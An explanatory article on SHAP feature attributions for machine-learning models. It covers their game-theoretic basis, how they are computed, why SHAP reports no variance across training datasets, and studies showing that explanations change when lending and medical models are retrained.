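# Why SHAP values come without a variance over training datasets, and why this matters for explaining high-risk AI

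## What does a SHAP value measure?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains an individual prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's input features, such as a person's income or age. Each feature gets one number, called its SHAP value or attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which takes its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a group should share what its members earn together. Each SHAP value describes one trained model, and the standard output doesn't show how much the value would have changed if the developers had trained on a different sample of people.

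Explaining a declined loan is a typical use of SHAP. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, an applicant turned down by a credit-risk model. The explanation lists her credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the features that counted most. Alice sees a ranked list, but each entry is based on a SHAP value, which is in the units of the model's output. To interpret that value, she would need to know what the lender compared her with.

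### The Shapley value

In their review, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the underlying idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Write v(S) for the profit when the group S turns up. An employee might add little to an empty office and a great deal to a full one, so no single comparison settles how much of the profit is hers. The Shapley value averages what she adds over all the groups she could join:

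$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all d players, and S runs over every coalition (group of players) that excludes player i. The square bracket is the gain when i joins S, and the fraction weights that gain.

Each weight is the share of orderings in which player i joins a particular coalition S. Suppose the d players enter a room one at a time in random order. In |S|!(d − |S| − 1)! of the d! possible orders, player i enters when exactly the members of S are already there. With three players, i enters first in two of the six orders, last in two, and second in two, once after each of the other players. The weights are therefore 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/3 for the coalition of both other players, and 1/6 for each coalition of one. The weights always sum to one, so *Statistical Inference and Learning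 for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) treats them as a probability distribution. The Shapley value is then the expected gain from adding i to a coalition drawn from that distribution.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule meets four requirements. The shares must add up to the value of the full group minus the value of the empty group (efficiency). Players who would add the same amount to every coalition must get equal shares (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything must get zero (the null player property). If two games are added together, each player's shares must add too (linearity). Lundberg and Lee extended a result of this kind to explanations of predictions. Their theorem gives a unique set of attributions only for a given model and a given rule for what a "missing" feature means.

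### The value function and the background data

That rule takes some inventing. An employee can stay at home, whereas a lender's model usually needs a value for every input before it can predict anything. SHAP gets round this by borrowing values from other people. The lender supplies a set of rows, the background data, often a sample of the training data. To find the value of a coalition S, the software keeps the applicant's own values for the features in S, copies the remaining values from a background row, and runs the model on the hybrid. It does the same with every background row and averages the predictions:

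$$v_x(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\;z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

In this value function, f is the trained model, x the applicant, z<sup>(k)</sup> the k-th of K background rows, and S̄ the features outside the coalition. With every feature present, the value is simply the model's prediction for the applicant. With none present, it is the average prediction over the background data. Efficiency therefore takes this form:

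$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i \;=\; f(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(z^{(k)}\bigr)$$

The attributions add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. A positive attribution raises the prediction relative to the average, and a negative one lowers it.

According to the SHAP software's documentation, attributions for a classifier built with XGBoost, a popular program for tree-based models, add up in log odds unless the user specifies otherwise. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). An attribution of 0.69 therefore doubles the predicted odds of default, which raises a 10% risk to about 18% and a 50% risk to about 67%.

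### A worked example

Take an invented lender whose model uses two features, income and debt, and predicts the risk of default as follows.

| Income | Debt | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 10% |
| low | normal | 20% |
| normal | high | 30% |
| low | high | 60% |

The background data consist of four earlier applicants, one for each combination of low or high income and low or high debt, and their average predicted risk is 30%. The new applicant has a low income and high debt. Her predicted risk is 60%, so the attributions to income and debt sum to 30 percentage points.

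Two intermediate values are still missing. If only her income is present, the model receives her low income each time, with normal debt from two background rows and high debt from the other two. The predictions are 20%, 20%, 60% and 60%, which average 40%. If only her debt is present, the predictions are 30%, 30%, 60% and 60%, which average 45%.

The two features can be added in either order. With income first, the value rises from 30 to 40 and then to 60, so income contributes 10 points and debt 20. With debt first, it rises from 30 to 45 and then to 60, so each feature contributes 15. Averaged over the two orders, the contributions are 12.5 points for income and 17.5 for debt. They sum to 30, as efficiency requires.

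The orders give different results because the model treats a low income and high debt as worse together than the sum of their separate effects. If a model only adds up the effects of its features, the order makes no difference and the calculation is much simpler. For a linear model with coefficient β<sub>i</sub> on feature i, the attribution is β<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>), where x<sub>i</sub> is the applicant's value and μ<sub>i</sub> is the background mean.

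Suppose the lender keeps the model and the applicant but swaps the background data for four people who all have a normal income and high debt. The average prediction is still 30%, and the gap is still 30 points. Giving the applicant her own debt now changes nothing, because everyone in the background data also has high debt, so income receives all 30 points and debt receives zero. Both attributions are correct, but the first explains why she is riskier than applicants in general, and the second explains why she is riskier than other people with high debt. Hwang and colleagues therefore treat the background distribution as part of the quantity a SHAP value estimates, so replacing it changes that quantity.

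### Marginal and conditional values

The example used the marginal value function, which fills in absent features without regard to the ones already present. The conditional alternative averages only over people who share the applicant's known values, so once her low income is present, it fills in her debt from the debts of low earners. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are statistically independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) illustrate the difference with a model that has two yes/no inputs, coded 1 and 0, and outputs the first. In the data the inputs always match, and each value is equally common. When both inputs equal 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2. Marginal SHAP values assign the whole difference of 1/2 to the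 first input, while conditional ones assign 1/4 to each input, even though the model ignores the second.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued that marginal expectations were the right target, not just an approximation. Using them means running the model on combinations of features that may not exist, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation. They recommended marginal values for a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know about the bank's own model. In their test on records from the lending site LendingClub, they moved applicants' features to the average one by one, in order of attribution, and the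 predicted log odds of default fell much further under the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because their model was linear in the log odds and a marginal attribution in such a model is exactly the change from moving that feature to its mean. The result of their other experiment was less predetermined. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and conditional values recovered more of the 40. Someone studying biology wants credit to spread to correlated genes, even those that a particular model doesn't use.

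According to Whitehouse and colleagues, the marginal version is the dominant one for explaining models, both in recent research and in the most common software.

### One applicant or the whole model

The attributions described so far are local, meaning that each belongs to a single prediction. Developers often also want to know a feature's global importance, which is how much it affects the model's predictions across many people. The usual measure is the mean absolute SHAP value, the average of the feature's attributions over many cases after dropping the minus signs so that increases and decreases do not cancel. Some analysts average the squared values instead.

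A feature can have a low mean absolute SHAP value even if it strongly affects the predictions for a few people. Suppose a past bankruptcy adds 30 points to the predicted risk, regardless of the applicant's other features, and one applicant in a hundred has one. Relative to the average applicant, the bankruptcy feature receives 29.7 points for that person and −0.3 for each of the other 99, so its mean absolute value is about 0.6. A feature that shifts everyone's prediction by one point, up or down, ranks higher. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found this pattern in a mortality model trained on the records of 14,407 Americans, where some medical measurements had low global importance but mattered strongly for a few individuals. A declined applicant therefore learns little about her own case from a global ranking.

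### How software computes the values

The formula uses the value of every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. With 20 features, there are 1,048,576 coalitions. At 100 background rows per coalition, explaining the prediction for one applicant would take about 105 million model runs. Practical algorithms either sample coalitions or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

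KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the founding paper, works with any model. It rests on their proof that Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted linear regression. Each data point in this regression is a coalition, the predictors are ones and zeros marking which features are present, and the outcome is the coalition's value. KernelSHAP normally samples a limited number of coalitions and fits the regression to those. With few features, it can use every coalition, which removes the randomness from sampling. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) notes that evaluating every coalition is enough to recover the Shapley values exactly.

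Permutation sampling also works with any model and follows the worked example more closely. It draws a random order, adds the features one at a time, records each change in the prediction, and averages over several orders. The SHAP package goes through each sampled order forwards and then backwards. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that, for this kind of paired sampling in general, one forward and backward pass gives the exact answer if the model has no interactions among three or more features. If the model has such interactions, the result is an approximation.

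TreeSHAP computes SHAP values for decision trees and for models that add up many trees, such as random forests and XGBoost models. Lundberg and colleagues found a way to track, in one descent through a tree, what proportion of all coalitions would end up at each leaf. By linearity, the attributions for the whole model are the sum of those for its trees. The calculation involves no sampling. On a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to reach comparable precision. When the user supplies background data, TreeSHAP returns the exact marginal values for those rows. Without background data, it can fall back on counts of how many training cases went down each branch. It then gives the same answer every time, but Chen and colleagues class that answer as a biased estimate of the conditional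 values.

KernelSHAP relies on sampling, so its results can vary between runs. Suppose four runs give an applicant's debt 10, 12, 14 and 12 points. The mean is 12. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean, here (4 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.4 points. When the numbers are estimates, each from its own sample, their standard deviation is called the standard error. It measures how far an estimate typically strays because of which sample was drawn. A single sample is often enough to calculate it. For the average of n independent measurements, the standard error is the standard deviation of the measurements divided by the square root of n, so 100 incomes with a standard deviation of 10,000 euros give an average with a standard error of about 1,000 euros.

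TreeSHAP calculates SHAP values from one trained model, one case to explain and one background dataset. For tree models, the SHAP documentation suggests a background dataset of 100 to 1,000 random rows, which may come from the training data. Apart from those rows, the training data affects the calculation only through the trained model. Repeated runs on the same inputs have a variance of zero, but this describes only the calculation, and the values would vary if the model were retrained on new data.

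## What is the missing variance, and why does SHAP not report it?

A lender's training data depends partly on chance, because other people from the same population could have applied. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) argues that analysts should therefore regard a trained model as a random variable. A feature with no real effect can receive a sizeable SHAP value by chance, especially when the dataset is small, and this apparent effect may disappear when averaged over several trained models.

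### Training-data variance

To keep track of what is random, write the attribution of feature j for applicant x as

$$\phi_j(x;\,D,\,s_m,\,s_e)$$

Here D is the training data. The training seed s<sub>m</sub> initializes the random-number generator used in training, and may determine a neural network's initial weights or the order of the training cases. The explainer seed s<sub>e</sub> does the same for SHAP's own sampling. Hwang and colleagues hold the dataset fixed, so their notation includes only the two seeds.

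The training-data variance is the variance that comes from D:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{D}\Bigl(E\bigl[\phi_j(x;D,s_m,s_e)\mid D\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The training-data variance measures how much the attribution for one applicant, whose details stay fixed, would vary across training sets of the same size drawn from the same population. It is defined by averaging the attribution over the seeds for each training set, then taking the variance of these averages across training sets. Its square root is the standard error of the attribution. If neither training nor SHAP involves any randomness, the averaging step is unnecessary, and the training-data variance is the variance of the attribution itself across training sets.

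An attribution can vary little across training datasets and still be wrong. If the risk of default rises steeply above a certain level of debt and the lender fits a straight line, every sample will produce much the same wrong line. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Golchian and Wright, 2025) compares the explanation of a trained model with the explanation one would get from the true relationship, and splits the expected squared error into a squared bias and a variance over trained models. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's excess prediction error in a similar way. One component, the approximation error, arises because the chosen type of model can't represent the true relationship, so new samples of the same size don't remove it.

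Golchian and Wright were mainly concerned with the randomness that comes from filling in missing data, which is easy to overlook. Analysts often fill in missing values once and then treat them as if they had been observed. In simulations with 1,000 cases, this made the estimated variance of global SHAP importance too small. Filling in the gaps several times, with different plausible values, usually gave better estimates.

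### Splitting the total variance

The law of total variance states that the variance of a quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Applying it twice, first with training sets as the groups and then with trained models, splits the total into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_j)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{D}\bigl(E[\phi_j\mid D]\bigr)}_{\text{training data}}+\underbrace{E_{D}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{s_m}\bigl(E[\phi_j\mid D,s_m]\mid D\bigr)\bigr]}_{\text{training procedure}}+\underbrace{E_{D,s_m}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{s_e}(\phi_j\mid D,s_m)\bigr]}_{\text{explainer}}$$

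Suppose a lender could draw two training sets, train two models on each, and run SHAP twice on every model. These invented numbers are the attributions to one applicant's debt, in percentage points.

| Training set | Training seed | SHAP run 1 | SHAP run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| A | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| B | 1 | 18 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 22 | 24 |

The averages for the two training sets are 13 and 21, each 4 points from the overall average of 17, so the training data contribute a variance of 16. Within each training set, the two models' averages lie 2 points either side of the set's average, which adds 4 for the training procedure. The two SHAP runs on each model lie 1 point either side of the model's average, which adds 1 for the explainer. The total variance is 21. A real lender has only one training set. If it has set A, retrains models on it and reruns SHAP on each, it finds a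 variance of 5. If it keeps one model and reruns only SHAP, it finds a variance of 1.

In some pipelines, a lender who reruns the training and the SHAP calculation on the same data gets identical attributions every time, however large the variance over training datasets is. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large coefficients, has a single best solution for given data and a given penalty strength. The training seed therefore makes no difference, and an exact SHAP calculation with fixed background data adds no randomness.

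Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, used the same law to separate the effects of data and training randomness on predictions. They trained 100 networks at each width. In networks already large for their task, the variance from training randomness shrank with further width, while the variance from the training sample levelled off and came to dominate. Retraining a wide network with new seeds would therefore have shown only a small part of the variance in its predictions. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) calls the two parts data uncertainty and procedural uncertainty, and gives a version of the split for error measures other than squared error.

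*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to attributions, with one term for model variability and one for explainer variability. The meaning of the model term depends on where the models come from. One option in the paper is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. In that case, the model term measures training-procedure variance, and the training-data variance is still missing.

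The split also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose training set A gives an attribution of 10 with seed 1 and 20 with seed 2, while training set B gives 20 with seed 1 and 10 with seed 2. Both training sets average 15, so the formula above assigns the whole variance of 25 to the training procedure and none to the training data. But both seeds also average 15, so a formula that began with the seeds would assign all 25 to the data. The variance comes from the combination of training set and seed, which statisticians call an interaction. A developer who keeps a single seed and changes only the training data will measure the interaction along with the training-data part. *What Causes the Test Error?* (Lin and Dobriban, 2020) found that in certain two-layer networks, the interaction between the training sample and the random starting weights could be larger than the effect of either alone.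 It gives interactions their own terms, as does *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020), which proves that only one such split treats all the sources alike and stays consistent when some of them are averaged out.

### Why SHAP can't supply the training-data part

Lundberg and Lee define an attribution as a function of a trained model f and a case x. Their axioms allow only one way to divide that model's prediction among the features, but the division may be very different for a model trained on another sample.

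One of SHAP's axioms, consistency, compares two models. If a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in the second model as in the first, its attribution in the second must be at least as large. This limits how the attributions of two given models can differ. But calculating a variance also requires the probability that training would produce each model, and the axioms don't include those probabilities.

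The software works from the same inputs. According to SHAP's documentation, the user can explain a linear model by supplying only its coefficients and intercept and the mean and covariance of the background data. The output is a table of attributions with a row for each case and a column for each feature. Suppose two lenders arrive at identical values for these inputs, one from 200 past applicants and the other from two million. Their SHAP values are also identical, although the smaller lender's would change far more with a new sample. The calculation can't distinguish the two lenders from these inputs alone, so it can't return the training-data variance for either.

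Retraining doesn't show how SHAP values vary across training datasets if the sample stays the same. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method, Shapley regression values, that trains a separate model for every subset of the features. It varies the features but keeps the same people in the training data, so it also produces a point estimate, a single number with no measure of its uncertainty. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) attribute unstable feature rankings to relying on a single model, not to SHAP, which they say computes each model's Shapley values correctly.

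### The standard error in a linear model

For linear regression, the missing variance has a simple formula. The model is

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_k \beta_k x_k$$

In such a model, averaging over the background data amounts to setting each absent feature to its background mean μ<sub>k</sub>. Adding feature j to any coalition therefore swaps β<sub>j</sub>μ<sub>j</sub> for β<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>, and because this gain is always the same, it is also the attribution:

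$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\mu_j)$$

With another training set, the estimated coefficient would change but the applicant's own value x<sub>j</sub> would not. If the background mean is fixed too, the attribution is the coefficient multiplied by a constant, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\phi_j)=|x_j-\mu_j|\;\mathrm{SE}(\beta_j)$$

Statistical packages routinely print the standard errors of the coefficients in an ordinary regression. An analyst can multiply a coefficient's standard error by an applicant's distance from the feature's mean to get the standard error of the attribution, which is zero for an applicant at the mean. The attribution grows in proportion to the same distance, so a feature's attribution is equally uncertain, relative to its size, for every applicant.

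### Two correlated features

Suppose the lender predicts a loss score from two features, total debt and monthly repayments, both standardised to mean zero and standard deviation one. Their correlation is 0.95, so people with large debts nearly always have large repayments. The true coefficients are both 0.3, and actual scores scatter around the true relationship with a variance of 1. The lender fits an ordinary regression to 200 past cases and knows the background means.

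A new applicant is two standard deviations above the mean on both features. Averaged over possible training sets, each feature's attribution is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the two features together put her predicted score 1.2 above the average prediction.

With n cases, noise variance σ² and correlation ρ, the standard error of each coefficient is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\beta_j)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,(1-\rho^2)}}$$

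The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of each feature's variance that the other feature can't predict, which is 0.0975 here. The 200 cases therefore estimate the two separate effects only as precisely as 19.5 cases with uncorrelated features would. The standard error is about 0.23 for each coefficient and twice as large, about 0.45, for each attribution.

The sum of the attributions is much more precise. A sample that overstates the effect of debt will usually understate the effect of repayments by a similar amount, because the data determine their joint effect well. The standard error of the sum of the coefficients is

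$$\mathrm{SE}(\beta_1+\beta_2)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n\,(1+\rho)}}$$

which is about 0.07 here, so the sum of the two attributions has a standard error of about 0.14. One quite ordinary training set would give the applicant 0.15 for debt and 1.05 for repayments, and another would give her the reverse. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 9% of training sets give a particular one of the two features a negative attribution. The two are almost never negative together, so in nearly one training set in five, either debt or repayments appears to lower her score when in truth it raises it.

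The same calculation with uncorrelated features gives a different pattern.

| | Correlation 0.95 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average attribution to each feature | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Standard error of each attribution | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Average sum of the two attributions | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Standard error of the sum | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Training sets that give a particular feature a negative attribution | 9% | 0.001% |

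Correlation makes each attribution about three times less precise but their sum slightly more precise. The applicant's predicted score is this sum plus the estimated average score, and it has a standard error of about 0.16 in the correlated case. The lender can therefore predict her score fairly precisely while knowing little about how to divide it between the two features.

How precisely the total is estimated depends on how closely she resembles past applicants, most of whom had repayments about as far above or below average as their debt. The total has a standard error of 0.07 for someone one standard deviation above the mean on both features, and 0.23 for someone one standard deviation above the mean on debt but average on repayments, which would be unusual in this population.

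A useless feature can also appear to matter. If debt had no true effect in this example, the standard error of its attribution would still be 0.45, and the attribution this applicant got from a single training set would average about 0.36 in size, whether positive or negative.

### Fixed or resampled background data

The example assumed that the background means were known. When the background rows come from the training data, a new training set changes them too. There are two ways to handle this:

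- **Fixed background.** The analyst uses the same background rows for every retrained model. All the variation then comes from the models, and the applicant's comparison group stays the same.
- **Resampled background.** The analyst draws new background rows with each training set. This imitates what would have happened if the developers had started with other data, and it includes the error in estimating the average applicant.

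In the correlated example, replacing the known means with the means of the 200 training cases changes the standard error of an attribution only in the third decimal place. If the lender uses 100 random background rows, the background mean has a standard error of 0.1, which alone gives the attribution a standard error of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. With two million training cases, the uncertainty in the coefficient would contribute less than 0.005, so the 100 background rows would be the larger source of variation. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) held a deep-learning model fixed and found that the SHAP values varied less from one background sample to the next as the samples grew.

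If the developers pick a random subset of the training data as background, the choice of rows is a random step in the SHAP calculation, so its effect is part of the explainer variance. Hwang and colleagues' notation also treats it this way, with the explainer seed controlling the background sample.

### Decision trees

A decision tree has no coefficients, but a similar formula covers part of its variance. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, prove that if the tree's splits stay fixed, each attribution is a weighted sum of the predictions at its leaves:

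$$\phi_j=\sum_{\ell} a_{j\ell}\,w_\ell$$

The weight a<sub>jℓ</sub> depends on the splits, the applicant and the background data. The leaf prediction w<sub>ℓ</sub> is the share of training cases in leaf ℓ that defaulted. If 10 of the 30 training cases in a leaf defaulted, the leaf predicts a risk of 33%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. One more case would change the prediction to 32% or 35%. Zhu and colleagues add a chosen number of imaginary cases with unknown outcomes and calculate the lowest and highest values each attribution could take. Their experiments showed that some people's attributions are fragile even when the splits don't change. However, this range depends on how many cases they add, and it does not measure the variance over samples from the population.

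A new sample can also change the splits, and the formula does not account for this. When two features carry nearly the same information, small differences in the data can determine which one a tree splits on first. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. According to Caraker and colleagues' analysis, the feature chosen first therefore gets most of the shared credit, because the other has less left to explain.

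Attributions from trees can therefore jump from one training set to the next. *RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models the attribution of one feature for one case as exactly zero with some probability, because the fitted trees may not use the feature, and otherwise as a draw from a continuous distribution. If an applicant's debt received 0 points in half of all training sets and 10 in the other half, the mean and standard deviation would both be 5, but no model would give it 5, so the variance alone would describe the possible attributions poorly.

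### Quantities that are easy to mistake for it

A SHAP summary plot shows a band of dots for each feature, with one dot per case. All the dots come from a single model, so their spread reflects differences between people, though it can be mistaken for a margin of error. In the correlated example, the dots for debt have a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is the coefficient times the feature's standard deviation. With 20,000 training cases instead of 200, the band would be about as wide, but the standard error of the applicant's attribution would fall from 0.45 to 0.045. A copy of the SHAP tutorial, notebook.community's *Explainable AI with Shapley values*, plots one feature's attributions in a linear model against the feature's values. The dots follow the model's average prediction at each value, shifted to have a mean of zero.

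The prediction's uncertainty is also different from the SHAP variance, as the applicant's loss score showed, but the two can be related. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured epistemic uncertainty, the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge, on three datasets. It found that adding small random errors to the inputs changed the ranking of features by SHAP value most for the cases with the most uncertain predictions. Because the errors were added to the inputs and not the training data, this is at best indirect evidence about training-data variance. Xiang and colleagues also mention methods that use Shapley values to divide a prediction's uncertainty among the features. Such a method can attribute most of the doubt about an applicant to a missing income record, but each feature's share is itself a point estimate.

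Other methods use variance to define importance. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) varies an applicant's features slightly around their actual values and measures how much the model's output varies. A feature is important if fixing it at its actual value removes much of that variation. For a linear model with independent disturbances, the attribution to feature j is −β<sub>j</sub>² times the variance of its disturbance. Art Owen's 2014 approach, restated in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), uses Shapley values to divide the variance of a model's output over a whole population of inputs among its features. Both calculations vary the inputs to a fixed model, so the lender with 200 training cases and the lender with two million would again get the same numbers.

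## How much do SHAP values change when the model is retrained?

The Golub dataset holds readings from 7,129 gene probes for 72 leukaemia patients, 47 with one form of the disease and 25 with another. Xiang and colleagues split these patients into training and test sets in three different ways and trained an XGBoost model each time. All three models classified every test patient correctly, giving a perfect macro F1 score. But the three genes with the highest SHAP importance changed from one split to the next, as did the sizes of their attributions. A laboratory that used the ranking to choose genes for costly follow-up tests would have chosen different genes after each split.

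The models in this experiment shared a fixed random seed, so the changes mainly reflect training-data variance. The test patients also changed, so some of the difference may come from averaging the attributions over different people. An image experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by explaining the same picture each time. Xiang and colleagues trained 50 models, each on a bootstrap sample (a new dataset drawn with replacement from the original) of CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small photographs. For a picture of a ship that most of the models classified correctly, the largest attribution fell on the water in one run and on the ship in another. This difference probably reflects both training-data and training-procedure variance, since training an image model usually involves random steps.

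### Model multiplicity

With 7,129 probes and only 72 patients, many different sets of genes can separate the two diseases. This is an example of model multiplicity: many models predict about equally well but work differently inside. It is also called the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of a crime. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the name into his field in 2001. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, define the Rashomon set as all the models f whose prediction error, or loss L, is within a small tolerance ε of the best model f*:

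$$L(f)\le L(f^{*})+\varepsilon$$

The lender with two correlated features had such a set. The two models that divided the credit between debt and repayments in opposite ways both had an expected squared error of about 1.005, compared with 1 for the true relationship, so the lender could hardly tell them apart by accuracy.

A Rashomon set has no variance of its own, because its definition doesn't specify how often training would produce each model. Researchers have to choose how to draw models from it, such as by resampling the data or changing only the seed.

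*Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) measured how much individual SHAP values change between models on two credit datasets and one of car-insurance claims. For each dataset, the researchers trained 100 models that differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training cases. They also trained 1,224 models of different types and settings, each on a random 70% of the development data, and kept the best 36. They used SHAP to explain every model's predictions for 1,000 people, with the same SHAP samples each time so that the explainer added no variation between models.

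The table gives the chance that two models from the same group lead to different explanations for the same person, averaged over the 1,000 people.

| | Credit-card default | Give Me Some Credit | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three features differ, seed only | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| Top three features differ, best 36 models | 79% | 60% | 77% |
| A top-five feature changes sign, seed only | 9% | 10% | 0.6% |
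| A top-five feature changes sign, best 36 models | 55% | 29% | 24% |

The top-three measure is strict, because it counts a difference even when the third and fourth features are almost equal and swap places. Sign changes matter more to an applicant, because the same feature raises her predicted risk under one model and lowers it under the other. The seed-only rows show variance from the training procedure. The best 36 models differ in type, settings, seed and training data, so their rows mix several sources of variance, and the gap between the two groups of rows can't be attributed to the data.

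Decisions changed less often than explanations. When Brunet and colleagues set the threshold so that half of all applicants were accepted, two models disagreed about an applicant in 4% to 13% of cases. A stable prediction did not reliably indicate a stable explanation. On two of the datasets, the uncertainty of a person's prediction had almost no correlation with how well the explanations agreed. On Give Me Some Credit, the correlation was between −0.34 and −0.58, so explanations tended to agree less when the prediction was more uncertain.

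Brunet and colleagues tested logistic regression and neural networks, and later work found similar changes in boosted trees. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 XGBoost models. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection depended on the model. Caraker and colleagues usually change only the seed between models, and if they did so here, this is training-procedure variance. The rate may be lower for real lenders, because the simulation deliberately included several features that could stand in for one another.

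### Do explanations fall into separate clusters?

If the attributions from retrained models form separate clusters, their mean may not match any of the models. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) looked for such clusters among models trained on two datasets. Breast Cancer describes 569 tumours with 30 features, and COMPAS records whether about 7,200 criminal defendants reoffended within two years. Bensmail split each dataset into training and test sets in ten ways, trained 1,000 logistic regressions per split, and calculated each model's mean absolute SHAP value for every feature on the test set.

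A clustering algorithm found two groups of explanations on every split. Their silhouette scores, which approach 1 when clusters are well separated, ranged from 0.76 to 0.82 for Breast Cancer and from 0.73 to 0.91 for COMPAS. Model accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, at about 97% for Breast Cancer and 69% for COMPAS.

Within each split, the runs differed because Bensmail varied the strength of the penalty on large coefficients by a factor of 10,000, not because of the data or the seed. When the penalty stayed the same, all 1,000 runs fell into one cluster. The experiment therefore measures training-procedure variance in a broad sense that includes the developer's choice of settings.

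The two clusters probably don't represent two distinct kinds of explanation. Before clustering, the algorithm subtracts the average explanation from each one and rescales the result to length one. If the attributions moved gradually along a straight line as the penalty changed, rescaling would send every point on one side of the average to +1 and every point on the other side to −1, producing two perfect clusters from a smooth progression. Bensmail argues that the penalty can't explain the clusters, since both contain nearly the full range of penalty strengths. But similar penalties give similar solutions in logistic regression, so this overlap is hard to reconcile with the method. The safer conclusion is that a developer can change the attributions considerably by choosing another penalty, with little loss of accuracy.

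The ten splits also give some evidence about how the training data affects the explanations. When Bensmail plotted the explanations of all 10,000 Breast Cancer models together, those from each split formed a separate arc. The main axis of the plot followed the penalty strength and accounted for 69% of the variation, while the axis that separated the splits accounted for 7%. These shares depend on how widely Bensmail varied the penalty. Each split also had its own test set, so the differences between splits may not come from the training data alone.

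Bensmail trained 1,000 random forests on each of five splits and reported two regions of explanations on the Breast Cancer data. The forests differed in both their internal random sampling and settings such as tree depth. This is again training-procedure variance, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the seed from that of the settings.

### New data compared with a new seed

Few studies vary the data and the seed separately. In one experiment, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on different random 80% subsets of a dataset, with the seed fixed. They compared these with models trained on the same data with different seeds. They called a pair of features unstable if the order of the two by global importance reversed in more than 10% of comparisons.

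Changing the data produced 45 unstable pairs and changing the seed produced 67. The average rank correlation between models (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.46 with new data and 0.39 with new seeds. Caraker and colleagues conclude that resampling the data causes comparable or greater instability, but only the highest reversal rate was greater with new data (51% against 47%). On the other two measures, changing the data caused somewhat less instability than changing the seed. However, two random 80% portions share 80% of their rows on average, so models trained on entirely new samples would probably have differed more. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that training-data variance can be about as large as training-procedure variance, even when the training sets overlap heavily.

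Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained small neural networks on bootstrap samples from three medical datasets and compared SHAP values across 20 of the networks. Each network used the patients' measurements differently. These differences probably come from both the resampled data and the random weights from which networks normally start. Averaging the predictions of many such networks made the predictions more stable, but left doctors without one consistent explanation.

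### Rankings in credit scoring and medicine

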